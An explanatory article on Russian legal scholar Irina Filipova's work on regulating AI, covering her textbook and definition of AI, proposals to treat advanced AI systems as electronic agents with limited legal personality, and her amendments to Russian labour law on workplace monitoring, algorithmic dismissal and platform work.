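# Irina Filipova's legal scholarship on regulating artificial intelligence in Russia

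## Who is Irina Filipova, and what does her AI law textbook teach?

Irina Anatolyevna Filipova is a Russian legal scholar who writes on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on employment. She is an associate professor in the department of labour and environmental law at Lobachevsky State University in Nizhny Novgorod. She holds the degree of candidate of legal sciences, which is roughly equal to a PhD. Her textbook, *Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, has had three editions since 2020.

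Irina Filipova's textbook introduces Russian master's students to four questions in AI law: who pays when an AI system causes harm, who owns what it produces, which uses a state should forbid, and how far existing law already covers these matters. It also includes her own definition of AI.

### From labour law to AI

Filipova turned to AI in about 2018. In *Правовое регулирование труда 2020* ("Legal Regulation of Labour 2020"), published in November 2018, she predicted serious changes to labour legislation within a few years, partly because of progress in AI systems. In March 2019 she published *Работник-робот* ("Worker-Robot"), an article on robots taking over people's jobs. Her book *Трансформация правового регулирования труда в цифровом обществе* (2019), subtitled "Artificial intelligence and labour law", is about the transformation of labour regulation in digital society.

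She published both articles as a member of the university's department of civil law and procedure. By 2020, when she published *Трудовое право*, an article on labour law and the information society, she had moved to her present department. Labour law remained her main subject even as her work on AI widened. In *Стратегия развития искусственного интеллекта и последствия ее реализации для трудового права*, Filipova (2022) examined what Russia's AI strategy would mean for labour law.

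Filipova has also held an academic post in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. Lobachevsky University's webinar notice *Регулирование искусственного интеллекта* (2023) lists her in April 2023 as head of the Central Asian research centre for AI regulation at Samarkand State University. According to Samarkand State University's *Public lecture on the Erasmus+ Jean Monnet project*, the centre began work in September 2023 on an EU-supported project, "Regulation of artificial intelligence: a European approach for Central Asia", which Filipova led. Samarkand State University's *Internship under the ERASMUS+ Jean Monnet project* records that she spent two weeks in early 2025 studying EU rules at universities in Rome and Bari.

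It is unclear whether she still heads the centre. Begishev and Tomashevski (2025), in *Новые исследования правового регулирования искусственного интеллекта и цифровизации сферы труда*, a review of recent books on AI and labour law, describe her as its current head. In April 2026, she listed only her Lobachevsky post in Tomashevski and Filipova (2026), *Metamorphoses of Labor Law Subjects in AI-driven World*. This is weak evidence that she has left, because she also listed only Lobachevsky in *Artificial intelligence, robot and neurotechnologies* (2024), and Samarkand still presented her as head of the centre in December 2024, in *Webinar and debates on the regulation of artificial intelligence*. It is safe to say only that she held the post from 2023 into 2025.

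She is also a deputy editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Digital Technologies and Law*, a Kazan journal that started in 2022. The journal's undated *Editorial Board* page lists her in that role, and she declared it as a competing interest in *Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article on China that she published there.

### Three editions and a course

Filipova wrote the textbook *Правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта* for a master's course of the same name, which Lobachevsky's law faculty introduced in 2020. Stanford had offered a course on regulating AI since 2018. Moscow State University and the Higher School of Economics introduced courses in 2021, and Kazan Federal University did so in 2022. In the introduction to the third edition, Filipova (2025) expects every Russian law school to teach the subject within a few years.

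The first edition appeared in 2020. The second, in 2022, was almost three times as long. The third runs to 321 pages and covers the law as it stood at the start of 2025, including the EU's AI Act, which did not exist in final form when the second came out. Samarkand State University has published the second and third editions in Uzbek translation. Through all this growth Filipova has kept the same arrangement of seven topics. In the 2025 edition their lectures take up 197 pages:

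| Topic | Subject | Pages of lectures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI is: concept, features, classifications, ways of building it | 23 |
| 2 | History, present state and prospects of AI | 20 |
| 3 | Why and how to regulate: approaches, principles, kinds of regulation | 30 |
| 4 | International law | 17 |
| 5 | The law of individual countries | 46 |
| 6 | AI and public law | 36 |
| 7 | AI and private law | 25 |

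Filipova justifies the textbook's order by comparing it to legal education, in which students learn the theory and history of the state before they study particular branches of law. In the same way, her students learn what AI is and where it came from before they study the rules. Topic 3 covers ethical codes and technical standards as well as law. The chapters on individual countries, including China and Canada, take up the most space.

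The rest of the book contains seminar plans with reading lists, exam questions, suggested student research topics, and 73 pages of tests, tables and other exercises.

Lobachevsky has also offered an open online version of the course since March 2021. By Filipova's count, about 2,700 people took it in five intakes between 2021 and 2023. More than 1,250 of them, a little under half, passed the tests and received certificates. The learners came from Russia, Belarus, Armenia and several Central Asian countries, among others. The online version reached far more people than one faculty's master's programme could, but these figures don't measure its influence on legal practice.

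### What counts as AI

A lawyer who wants to regulate AI has to decide what falls under the word. Filipova begins with human intelligence, which she describes as the capacity to interpret information from outside correctly and to adapt to new situations. She then takes up four views of AI set out by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in their standard computer science textbook: systems that think like people, act like people, think rationally, or act rationally. No definition satisfies all specialists, she concedes. Her own rests on six features that, in her view, characterise any AI system:

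1. It can learn, meaning that it can take in new knowledge from outside.
2. It has at least some autonomy and can act without human intervention. Together with the first feature, this makes it capable of teaching itself.
3. It is creative, which she derives from the first two features: it can produce something that did not exist before.
4. It is rational, in the sense that it can choose the best of the available solutions.
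5. It includes software, which either people or other AI systems have made. She expects the latter to become more common.
6. It can act in the virtual world as well as the physical one.

Filipova uses these to define AI as an artificially created system that shows learning ability, autonomy, creativity and rationality in its decisions, and that can act in virtual space and influence the physical world. She adds three criteria, borrowed from a European Law Institute proposal, to distinguish such a system from ordinary data processing: the large amount of data or specialist knowledge used to build it, its ability to generate new know-how, and a degree of uncertainty about its results.

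The fifth feature is a strength because it lets Filipova's definition cover both AI systems designed by humans and those built by other AI systems. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission defined AI systems as designed by humans, which could leave a gap once AI systems build other AI systems.

Creativity is harder to defend as a requirement. Filipova lists computer vision among the main AI technologies, yet a camera system that matches faces against a database doesn't invent anything, so on a strict reading it fails her third test. Learning is a similar problem, because many systems stop learning once their developers have finished training them. The EU's AI Act, which she quotes, avoids this problem by providing only that a system "may" adapt after deployment. Her definition could still work if every feature were a matter of degree, but she expressly says this only about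 autonomy. The problem matters little in a lecture, but if a statute used her definition, a developer could argue that its product is not creative and so falls outside the law.

### The definition in Russian law

Filipova presents her account of AI alongside the one in Federal Law No. 123-FZ of 24 April 2020. That law set up an experiment in Moscow, with special rules meant to help companies develop and introduce AI. Article 2 defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and searching for solutions without a predetermined algorithm. Its results on specific tasks must be at least comparable with those of human intellectual activity. The set includes computing and communications infrastructure, software, and the processes and services for handling data and finding solutions.

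Both definitions include learning, but only 123-FZ sets a threshold based on human performance. A translation program that learns but translates far worse than a person would therefore seem to fall outside the statute. The statute also does not mention creativity, so it avoids the face-matching problem.

Filipova and the statute also seem to define different things, since she defines a system and the statute defines a set of solutions. She plays down this difference by tracing the statutory wording to an older Russian term, "hardware-software complex", which she treats as equivalent to "AI system". On her reading, the law is therefore also based on the system. This reading is convenient for teaching and brings Russian law closer to the EU's, but it fits the statute only loosely. The statutory list includes services and communications networks, and it would be odd to call a network an AI system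 merely because one runs on it.

The Moscow law was not meant as a general code for AI. A broader federal law was still a draft in March 2026, when Paschenko (2026), a lawyer at Kuban State University, published an analysis of it.

The National Strategy for developing AI up to 2030 sets out Russian policy on AI. President Putin approved it by Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019 and amended it in February 2024. Its principles for developing and using AI are binding on those who carry out the Strategy. Begishev and Tomashevski single out the principle of technological sovereignty, under which Russia should keep a sufficient degree of independence in AI, including by giving preference to domestic technology, and in the long run should develop AI on domestic hardware and software. The Strategy defines an AI "model" as a computer program or part of one, which Filipova regards as a simplification.

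In Topic 3, Filipova gives particular attention to a dispute among lawyers about whether a sufficiently independent AI system should be treated, at least in part, as a subject of law rather than an object. A subject of law is a person or organisation that the law treats as able to hold rights and bear duties. An object of law is something that legal relations are about, such as a thing, a program or other property, and it cannot itself hold rights or duties. For example, a delivery robot is an object and the company that runs it is a subject. The company can buy, sell and insure the robot, and if the robot injures someone, the victim sues a person or a company.

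### What the reviewers made of it

Begishev and Tomashevski reviewed the 2025 edition together with Filipova's 2021 book on digital technology and labour and a Belarusian volume on AI law. They rank her among the best-known legal scholars of AI and digital labour in Russia and abroad. They call the textbook fundamental, interdisciplinary and innovative, and recommend it to teachers and doctoral students as well as its intended readers, master's students. They also like the short conclusions that end each chapter, which help students organize what they have learned.

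The reviewers' first objection concerns the last two topics, which Filipova divides into public law and private law. Public law, roughly, governs relations with the state, and private law governs relations between people or companies. The reviewers doubt that the two can be separated so sharply, because many branches of law contain both, including labour law, business law and social security law. Labour law is an awkward example for Filipova because it is her own speciality. An employment contract is an agreement between two parties, but the state sets minimum conditions and sends inspectors to enforce them. If an employer uses software to choose whom to dismiss, both public and private law are involved.

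The overlap is a minor problem, since a textbook has to divide its material somehow and a lecturer can quickly point the overlap out. More seriously, Begishev and Tomashevski cannot tell whether Filipova thinks rules on AI belong in a single branch of law or across most branches. She places information law among the branches of public law, but some scholars now write of a separate "digital law", and work is under way on a Digital Code for Russia. Where AI rules belong bears on whether legislators should write one AI statute or amend many existing ones.

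They also find two questions unresolved: which principles should balance innovation against citizens' rights, and who should be liable when a "smart" robot causes harm. They add that Filipova has taken up the liability question in recent articles.

The praise comes from close colleagues. Tomashevski co-wrote *The Concept of a Digital Employment Relationship* with Filipova, published in the same year as the review, as well as the 2026 paper. Russian Science Foundation grant No. 25-28-00511 paid for both his share of the review and their later article. Begishev is chief editor of the journal where Filipova is a deputy editor-in-chief, and both reviewers work at Kazan Innovative University, which publishes the journal. Yulia Kharitonova of Moscow State University, one of the two academics who reviewed the textbook before publication, is also on the journal's editorial board. Such ties are hard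 to avoid in a small, young field and do not make these colleagues' judgement wrong, but their praise is poor evidence of how Russian lawyers in general regard the book. Their criticisms deserve more weight, since colleagues this close had little reason to look for faults.

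## Does Filipova think AI should be an object or a subject of law?

Filipova would keep AI among the objects of law for now, but she would give some advanced systems a few of the powers of a legal subject. She sets out this position at length in *Future of the Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written with Vadim Koroteev, then a fourth-year law student at Lobachevsky. The paper leaves aside the many "electronic assistants" with narrow functions and focuses on robots and generative models that are getting closer to strong AI, meaning AI comparable to human intelligence across tasks.

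### How Russian law treats AI now

No country's law treats AI as a subject today. In Russia, the rules depend on whether the system has a body. Filipova calls an AI system with a body, such as a robot, "cyber-physical", and one that exists only as software "virtual".

A robot is a thing under Article 128 of the Civil Code, which lists the objects of civil rights. Filipova and Koroteev think it also resembles an indivisible thing under Article 133, because separating the software from the body would destroy the robot or change its purpose.

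A virtual system falls under the part of the Civil Code on intellectual property, which has no special rules for AI. Filipova and Koroteev conclude that such a system should count as a "complex object", a single product that combines several protected works. Calling it a computer program would be simplest, because Russian law protects programs in the same way as literary works. But the code defines a program as a set of data and commands, while the definition of AI in Federal Law No. 123-FZ also includes infrastructure and services.

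They also want the law to treat advanced systems as a "source of increased danger". Under this Russian rule, the possessor of a car, for example, must pay for the harm it causes even if not at fault, except in cases such as force majeure. Courts now decide case by case whether an object qualifies. Filipova and Koroteev argue that advanced AI does, because it can make decisions that depart from its original program. A phone app with a little AI would not qualify. They also approve of a 2017 proposal by two Russian lawyers, Arkhipov and Naumov, for a special category of property "capable of autonomous actions".

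They complain that object status leaves only the producer, the owner or the user to pay for harm by an increasingly autonomous system, or to own what it creates with hardly any human input. For harm, this complaint is weaker than it looks, because liability for a source of increased danger does not depend on fault and so applies even when nobody could foresee what the machine would do. Lawmakers would still have to choose between owner and producer, but making the machine a legal subject would not settle that choice either. A rule about dangerous objects does not help with contracts, however, because it does not determine whether an agreement binds anyone.

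### Three models of legal personality

The individual model would give an AI system a status close to a human being's. Its supporters argue that the Russian Constitution does not define a person and that a highly developed intellect sets people apart from other living things, so an artificial intellect of the same level could qualify as a person. They add that law has gradually recognised groups of people it once excluded, and some want to protect machines from possible suffering. The rights they propose include freedom, privacy (nobody may tamper with the software), copyright, limited property rights and access to electricity. They leave out a right to life because the system is not alive. The system's duties would come from Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety last.

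Filipova and Koroteev call this model unrealistic under current law. They argue that a test of consciousness would be vague and that a state could abuse it to strip citizens of their status. Roman slaves were conscious but lacked legal personality, while a patient in a coma keeps it in full. They also argue that a machine follows a program and its morals come from its makers, so it cannot make the personal moral choices that legal decisions require. Finally, they say that people created law to serve human interests, and that the international consensus on human rights would not survive if machines had the same standing as people.

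The coma example is a good argument against requiring consciousness of everyone, but a weak one against a rule under which humans are persons by birth and a conscious machine may become one too, because no human could lose personhood under that rule by lacking consciousness.

The collective model borrows from company law. A company is a legal fiction that can own property and go to court despite having no mind. AI systems would become a new kind of legal person through registration. Nobody would have to decide whether a machine thinks or feels, and tax authorities and trading partners could use the register to check whom they were dealing with. Filipova and Koroteev see some potential in this model, but they think the comparison with companies fails because people are behind every decision a company makes, whereas an AI system can decide without them once it is running. An AI system also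 lacks the organisational unity that Russian law requires of a legal person, and forcing AI into company law could hold back innovation.

These objections are in tension. The authors argue against the individual model because AI follows a program and so isn't autonomous enough, but they argue against the collective model because AI is too autonomous. Their case for increased danger also relies on AI departing from its program. They could answer that a machine may run unsupervised and still have no aims of its own, and they do speak of "quasi-autonomous decisions". But then the machine's aims come from people, as a company's do, which makes their objection to the collective model much weaker.

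Under the gradient model, legal personality comes in degrees, and an AI system gets a limited set of rights and duties for certain purposes only. The name comes from Diana Mocanu, a researcher at Leuven University. Filipova and Koroteev think this model has the best chance of becoming law, and they distinguish two versions of it.

An electronic person would be a new category of legal subject with its own registered rights and duties. A system would start out as its developers' intellectual property and become a person after certification and registration. Its powers would match its function, and some types would need a licence. The advantage is clarity, because the state and the owner could check that a self-learning system has not gone beyond its powers. However, the change would require deep reform of at least constitutional and civil law, and existing legal subjects might lose some of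 their rights to electronic persons. Filipova and Koroteev consider electronic persons premature, at least until strong AI appears.

An electronic agent would be a quasi-subject, with only some elements of legal personality. It could make contracts for its owner, who would authorise it through what Filipova and Koroteev call a "unilateral agency agreement". The phrase is awkward because an agreement needs two parties, and it is disputed whether the system can be a party at all. A statute could avoid this problem by letting the owner register the agent and list its powers.

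### The Grishin draft and Filipova's own solution

The idea of AI as an agent entered Russian lawmaking with a 2016 draft amendment to the Civil Code. The draft became known as the Grishin law, after Dmitry Grishin, who founded the investment fund Grishin Robotics and chaired the board of the internet company Mail.Ru Group.

As Filipova and Koroteev describe it, the draft divided robots into two types. Ordinary robots would be a special form of property, and rules on animals might apply to them by analogy. A robot would become an agent if its design suited it to civil transactions and its owner decided to use it for them. Such a robot would have separate property, pay its debts from that property and in some cases take part in civil court proceedings. In her 2024 article on robots and neurotechnologies, Filipova notes that neither this draft nor a 2021 bill on the circulation of robots won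 approval.

Filipova and Koroteev fault the draft for leaving out software without a body. They argue that strong AI could exist in virtual form and control less intelligent robots, so a law on robots alone would not cover the more important system.

They propose adding AI systems to the Civil Code's list of objects and then treating some of them as electronic agents, depending on what each system can do. Both robots and software could qualify. An agent would have certain rights and could carry out some duties, but a human would bear the final responsibility. This differs greatly from the Grishin draft, under which the robot itself would pay.

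### An illustration: the wrong amount of flour

Suppose a baker uses a software agent to buy flour. The agent orders forty tonnes instead of four, and the supplier demands payment. The case is invented, and the answers below are inferences from the general description of each model.

| Model | Whose contract is it? | Who pays the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Object of law (now) | The baker's, made with a tool | The baker, who might then claim against the developer |
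| Individual personality | The system's | The system, from whatever property the law lets it own |
| Collective personality | The system's, as a registered legal person | The system, from its own assets |
| Electronic person | The system's, if the purchase is within its registered powers | The system, from its own assets |
| Electronic agent in the Grishin draft | The agent's, but only if it is a robot | The agent, from its separate property |
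| Electronic agent in Filipova and Koroteev | The baker's, made through the agent | The baker, in the end |

The baker pays under current law and would also pay under Filipova and Koroteev's proposal. The new status could settle how far an agent's mistakes bind its owner. For example, a register might show that the baker's agent may not order more than ten tonnes, and a supplier who ignored the limit would have a weaker claim. That would be useful, but legislators could write the same rule for software that remains an object.

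It is also unclear which human is responsible. In the baker's case, the owner is the natural candidate. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the candidates include the owner, the operator and the developer, and Filipova and Koroteev don't choose between them. Begishev and Tomashevski's complaint about liability in Filipova's textbook therefore applies here too. They cite two 2024 articles as taking up the question, but the one on robots and neurotechnologies contains no rule on who pays.

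### What would an electronic agent pay with?

Filipova and Koroteev call property the most problematic issue for electronic agents, because an agent without assets cannot pay its debts. They don't settle whether the agent they propose would have assets.

In *Правосубъектность искусственного интеллекта в свете концепций римского права* ("Legal personhood of AI in the light of Roman law"), Rybin (2025) compares AI to the Roman slave, who was legally a thing but could manage a *peculium*, a fund that the master set aside. Anyone with a claim from a deal with the slave sued the master, whose liability was limited to the size of the fund. Rybin, a postgraduate at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, discusses Filipova and Koroteev's proposal and agrees that "quasi-subject" is the best available concept, because AI fits none of the models of personality in current Russian law.

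If the baker set aside 300,000 roubles for the software agent, the supplier could recover up to that amount. The agent would own nothing, so it would not have to be a full subject of law. But the supplier would bear any loss above that amount, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that a human remains responsible.

Rybin prefers to make the producer liable for harm, because producers control the technology more than users do, but only if the producer knew of the danger or was in a position to know. He also points out that even developers often can't predict what their systems will do, so this condition could leave victims with nothing when the machine acted most independently. The rule on sources of increased danger would protect them better.

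### Does consciousness matter after all?

Filipova and Koroteev write that strong AI, unlike weak AI, will possess consciousness, and the Russian original is just as definite. In support, they say consciousness requires a system to combine text, images, sound and other data into a coherent picture of the world. They present this as only one necessary condition, so a system could meet it and still not be conscious.

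The claim also fits poorly with the rest of their argument. They reject consciousness as a criterion for personality, yet they would reconsider electronic persons once strong AI arrives. If consciousness is irrelevant, their reason must be what strong AI can do. That view is defensible and fits their emphasis on function, but they would have to specify which abilities justify the change and why an electronic agent with a human behind it would no longer be enough.

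### Uvarkin's case against any AI personality

In *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* ("The autonomy of a person and the autonomy of AI systems"), Gennady Uvarkin (2026), the head of a Moscow law firm, rejects even the electronic agent. He argues with Arkhipov and Naumov rather than Filipova, but his objections also bear on her proposal.

Uvarkin thinks lawyers confuse two meanings of autonomy. An AI system is autonomous in that it works without outside control, while a person is autonomous in Kant's sense, meaning that their will is a law to itself. He grants that AI already exceeds humans in computing and analytical ability, but he holds that only a being that forms its own intentions can be a subject of law. One of his examples is a pair of Facebook chatbots from 2017 that invented their own language while learning to negotiate with each other. They improved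 their tactics but did not refuse the task their developers had set, which he would have seen as a sign of autonomy.

Refusal is a doubtful test of free will. Chatbots refuse many requests because their developers trained them to, and Uvarkin would hardly count that. His concern must be where the aims come from. But human aims also have causes, including biology and upbringing. Uvarkin considers this point, which he takes from the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky, and replies only that such causes cannot explain more complex acts such as self-sacrifice.

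His practical argument is stronger, and it does not depend on free will. The only purpose he can find for an electronic agent is to carry liability, and for that it would need property separate from that of the company that runs it. But lawyers already use companies to separate property and assign liability, and a company's decisions always trace back to people. Another legal fiction would only free the developers and operators who caused the harm from liability. The law already handles trading robots well without one. These robots can buy and sell securities automatically, but a 2021 Bank of Russia directive treats the ones used by investment advisers as computer programs, and the order to the broker goes out in the client's name.

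Filipova and Koroteev can answer the objection that electronic agents would let people escape liability, since their proposal keeps a human liable. They would have a harder time showing that the agent is needed. An agent with its own property can shield its owner, as a company can, while the owner of an agent without property pays, as under current law. Their article does not give a case that neither a company nor a rule on authorised software could handle, which they would need to defend the idea.

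### Neurotechnologies, cyborgs and the metaverse

In her 2024 article on robots and neurotechnologies, Filipova first distinguishes robots from AI. Many robots contain no AI, because they follow a fixed program or only adapt a repetitive task to new conditions, and much AI has no body. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested electronic personality for complex autonomous robots, but after criticism, later EU documents turned to AI in general. Filipova thinks the law is moving towards common rules for robots and AI, with stricter rules where the risk is greater. She thinks that if anything needs special treatment, it is virtual systems, because nobody can physically isolate them.

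Neurotechnologies in the narrow sense record brain activity directly or act on the brain, as implants do. Filipova expects them to join people and AI into cyborgs with a hybrid intelligence. Such devices could expose or manipulate a person's mind, and she holds that the law should limit their use. She cites a 2020 resolution in which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called for limits on research as well, with special bodies to supervise it. She also reports other scholars' proposal for "neurorights", such as mental privacy and mental integrity, but does not draft any herself. For AI, the legal limits under discussion before 2023 covered only its use, but she predicts that a public debate on limiting its development is now inevitable.

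*Intelligent Robots, Cyborgs, Genetically Enhanced Individuals, Chimeras* (Filipova, 2024) extends the problem to biology. A chimera is an organism with cells from different species, such as an animal embryo with human cells. Scientists hope to grow human organs in animals for transplants, and some already discuss the prospect of animals with human-like brains. Filipova is concerned that new beings whose minds equal or surpass ours could change the position of humans in society. She calls for special rules on each new type of being, partly to give people more time to consider the matter. She also cites a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, that strong AI is five to twenty years away, which may not leave much time.

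Her 2023 arguments about machines don't transfer easily to cyborgs or to animals with human-like brains. A cyborg who starts out human is already a subject of law, so the open questions concern the implant and any special rights, which she has since discussed for cyborg employees. An animal with a human-like brain is legally an object, but nobody programmed its feelings, so it can't be denied the status of a subject on the ground that its morals come from its makers.

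*Creating the Metaverse* (Filipova, 2023) describes the metaverse as a shared virtual world where people would work, study and trade through digital avatars. Filipova thought it highly likely to emerge within two decades. Headsets would record where users look and what their faces and voices reveal about their emotions. Users could impersonate others, and children would be hard to protect. She argues for new constitutional rights and changes in individual branches of law, and accepts that states may need experimental legal regimes, meaning special rules applied on a trial basis. The privacy problem would arise even if her forecast is wrong, because headsets can collect such data without a metaverse.

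She also expects virtual AI to suit the metaverse, where a robot's body would give it no advantage. People there would deal with AI-controlled avatars as well as with each other. If one of those avatars sold someone a worthless plot of virtual land, the Grishin draft would not have applied, because it did not cover software without a body. Filipova and Koroteev's concept of an electronic agent could cover the sale, but the buyer would still have to identify the person to sue.

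## How does Filipova expect AI to change labour law?

Filipova expects AI to force a rewrite of much of Russia's Labour Code, and later to raise the question of whether a machine can be an employee. She began arguing for changes to the law in 2018, calling for limits on devices that track workers and for rules to exclude discrimination through big data (Filipova, 2018). She makes her case in detail in her 2020 article on labour law and the information society.

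### Why an industrial code falls short

Labour law took shape in industrial society, and Filipova thinks many of its rules don't fit workplaces full of sensors, robots and software. Monitoring is her clearest example. Employers may check whether people are doing their jobs, and Russian courts let them monitor work computers. As she describes the law, monitoring is illegal only if the employer uses banned equipment, gives no warning, or collects information that clearly has nothing to do with the job.

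Those limits do little about headgear that tracks brain waves and emotions, or about software that combines camera footage, internet traffic and outside databases into a profile predicting how a worker will behave. Filipova cites Sychenko, another Russian labour lawyer, who writes that the European Court of Human Rights expects an employer to choose the least intrusive method that works, while Russian courts start from the employer's right to check on workers and don't ask whether a milder method would work. Russia left that court's jurisdiction in 2022, so the comparison is now only an argument for changing Russian law.

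Robots complicate the rules on working time because they need no sleep or holidays, so a person who supervises a continuous automated process may never clearly be off duty. Robots also bring new dangers, such as hacked machines and the strain of keeping up with their pace.

Filipova also discusses algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, direct, monitor, assess or dismiss workers. She reports that Amazon already dismisses people automatically based on sensor data where the law allows it. Russian law doesn't allow this. But she adopts the American labour lawyer Cynthia Estlund's point that rules making dismissal expensive give employers a reason to buy robots. If that is right, simply strengthening the old protections could speed up the replacement of people.

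Filipova also cites a 2018 estimate that automation could eliminate up to 40–50% of jobs within 15 years. Most of her proposals would make sense even if that figure is far too high, because monitoring affects people who keep their jobs.

### Her amendments

The 2020 article proposes changes to whole parts of the Labour Code:

- Employers would face limits on using AI in hiring. Her model is a 2019 Illinois law on video interviews, under which the employer must explain how the system works and get the applicant's consent. She would also restrict systems that read emotions or mental health.
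- The law would limit high-tech monitoring and data mining, especially where devices don't separate working time from private time.
- Rules on working time and rest would protect people whom an employer can now reach at any hour.
- New safety standards would cover people who work beside robots.
- An employer could not lay off people whose work AI has taken over without retraining them or helping them find another job.
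- The workforce would have to consent to new jobs that involve working with robots, and workers' representatives would have to approve the replacement of people by AI.
- Labour law would extend to people who work through online platforms and, later, to people with complex neuroimplants.

Filipova calls one proposal from other lawyers debatable. It would hold employers that use AI to monitor workers more strictly liable for harm, even when the worker was at fault, on the theory that the system could have predicted the risk.

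Filipova opposes legal limits on the technology itself because Russia would fall behind, and she points out that the National Strategy also favours faster adoption. But she wants labour law to slow the changes enough for workers to adapt. The duties to retrain people and to get approval would do that by making it slower and more expensive to replace workers. She doesn't say how much the law could slow the replacement of workers before it also held back the technology.

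### An illustration: the stock clerk

Suppose a warehouse stock clerk wears a wristband that records her movements, and software uses the data to predict whether she will slow down or quit. A year later, the company buys a program that does all her work.

| What the company does | Labour Code and data law now | With Filipova's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks her during the shift | Legal if it warns her, the device is permitted and the tracking relates to her job | Legal within new limits on high-tech monitoring |
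| Builds a profile to predict her behaviour | General data rules apply, such as collecting no more than the purpose requires | Specific limits on data mining apply |
| Lets software alone decide to dismiss her | Illegal | Illegal |
| Makes her redundant because a program does her work | Legal, with two months' notice, an offer of any suitable vacancy and severance pay | Legal only if it also retrains her or helps her find work, and her representatives approve |

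The ban in the third row comes from Article 86 of the Labour Code. Companies could easily evade it if a manager could sign whatever the software recommends. In *Трудоправовые аспекты использования искусственного интеллекта* ("Labour-law aspects of the use of AI"), a dissertation at Moscow State University, Ivan Krylov (2024) proposes that a person's involvement should count only if they have the authority, the skills and a real opportunity to check the software's decision and overturn it. Otherwise, under his test, the company has broken the ban. Filipova was one of the three official opponents, or outside examiners, at the defence.

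Krylov would also give the clerk the right to know when the company has used AI in a decision about her and, on written request, to learn the reasons. If she showed that the company had not done all it could to prevent discrimination, for example by checking the software for bias, the company would have to prove that it had not discriminated. These rights would help her more directly than Filipova's 2020 list, which provides for such an explanation only in hiring. But Krylov would allow fully automated decisions if the employee agrees in writing, and a clerk who is afraid of losing her job will probably agree.

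The biggest difference between the two columns is in the last row. Krylov agrees that redundancy can follow when a program takes over all of a worker's duties, but he warns against protections that cost employers too much, because employers might then give up on AI and the economy would become less competitive. Filipova's duty to retrain has a related weakness because it binds only companies that already employ people. A competitor that opens a fully automated warehouse has nobody to retrain, so it could undercut the company that kept its staff. A fund paid for by all employers in the industry would avoid this, but Filipova proposes a duty on the individual employer. She also does not say what happens if the clerk's representatives refuse approval.

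### The 2021 book and platform work

Filipova gathered her research in a monograph, *Влияние цифровых технологий на труд* ("The impact of digital technologies on labour", 2021). The first of its nine chapters introduces the digital transformation of work, the next seven cover technologies from AI and robotics to virtual reality and blockchain, and the last sets out the coming changes in labour regulation.

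Tomashevski's 2022 review welcomed the book but complained that it merely mentions platform work, on pages 13 and 14. He thought this a serious gap because labour law usually doesn't cover people who work through platforms. He also found the half-page conclusion too short, since the interesting proposals were in chapter nine. Begishev and Tomashevski repeated both criticisms in 2025.

The criticism is fair of the book but less fair of Filipova's work as a whole. In a 2020 article, she had already discussed drivers for Yandex and Uber, who have no employment contract and whom the app can cut off automatically when their rating falls. The article overstates the scale of the problem, however, because it cites an International Labour Organization figure of more than half of all workers, which covers atypical work in general, not just platform work. Tomashevski and Filipova put platform work at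 3–5% of employment in most countries and 4.6% in Russia in 2023.

Tomashevski and Filipova's 2026 paper also covers who the employer is when an app assigns work, a question the monograph skipped. They discuss a proposal by the labour lawyers Jeremias Prassl and Martin Risak to identify the employer by its functions, such as hiring and dismissing workers, providing work and pay, and managing the business. A platform and its client may share these functions. Tomashevski and Filipova think the platform is only a complex program, so the employer must be the person or company that owns and runs it. They would recognise an employment relationship where someone works through a platform regularly, depends on it for income and is subject to its algorithmic control.

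Russia's Federal Law No. 289-FZ of 31 July 2025 describes relations between a platform's operator and the individuals who work through the platform as a matter of civil law. *Федеральный закон о платформенной экономике* (2026), an article on that law, argues that the relationship nevertheless resembles employment. Filipova still wants labour law to cover platform workers, which would reverse the legislators' choice.

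### Can labour law become too protective?

Labour law mixes private and public law, and the public side protects the employee as the weaker party. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Russian Law*, Filipova argues that AI gives employers new advantages and that legislators respond with more bans and duties to restore the balance, which leaves less room for agreement. If the process goes far enough, she argues, the employment contract will lose its central place and labour law will become a part of public law that leaves the parties no discretion. She presents platform workers as part of the answer to this problem.

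The danger that agreement will disappear from labour law is easy to overstate, because mandatory rules are often minimums. A minimum wage, for example, doesn't stop anyone from negotiating a higher one. Agreement would disappear only if legislators fixed the terms, which is a much bigger step than adding protections. The duty to retrain and limits on monitoring in Filipova's earlier list are also the kind of rules she now worries about, so her argument counts against them. Her consent requirements fit her argument better, since they leave something to negotiate.

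One of Filipova's four remedies is to include platform workers in labour law. This would bring more people under an employment contract, but it would also subject them to mandatory rules that don't apply to them now, so it is an odd way to strengthen private law. Another is to tailor the terms of contracts to the individual. That would suit a programmer whom several companies want to hire, but a stock clerk has little to bargain with, and labour law has minimum standards to protect workers in her position when they bargain alone.

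The third remedy, a right for employees to use AI assistants, is more promising. If the employer's software has upset the balance, giving the worker her own software deals with the cause. The clerk's assistant could check her pay or explain a new contract clause. The right would need limits, because an assistant that reads stock records could leak the company's secrets. The fourth remedy is to use new legal tools that AI makes possible. One might be machine-readable law, which programs could process directly. Filipova discusses it in her 2020 article and cites Stanford researchers who see potential for it in workplace safety standards.

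In *Labor law in the AI era*, Kursova (2026), who teaches at the University of Tyumen, shares the worry that AI will deepen the imbalance between employer and employee. She also sees branches of law converging because of AI. But she expects labour law to move towards a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. Krylov also recommends this approach, and classifies systems as high-risk if they affect hiring or dismissal, threaten life and health, or process sensitive data such as biometrics. A risk-based approach could ease Filipova's problem, since legislators would regulate software that selects people for dismissal without regulating software that schedules meetings.

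### Digital employees and digital employers

Filipova has long expected AI to become a party to the employment relationship as well as a tool the employer uses. Her 2019 book on labour law in digital society describes four stages. In the first, software and robots take over some of people's tasks. In the second, new technologies spread and reshape markets. In the third, people work next to "smart" robots that are themselves subjects of labour law. In the fourth, the robots displace people. Citing expert forecasts, she thought it realistic that robots would become legal subjects by 2030–2035.

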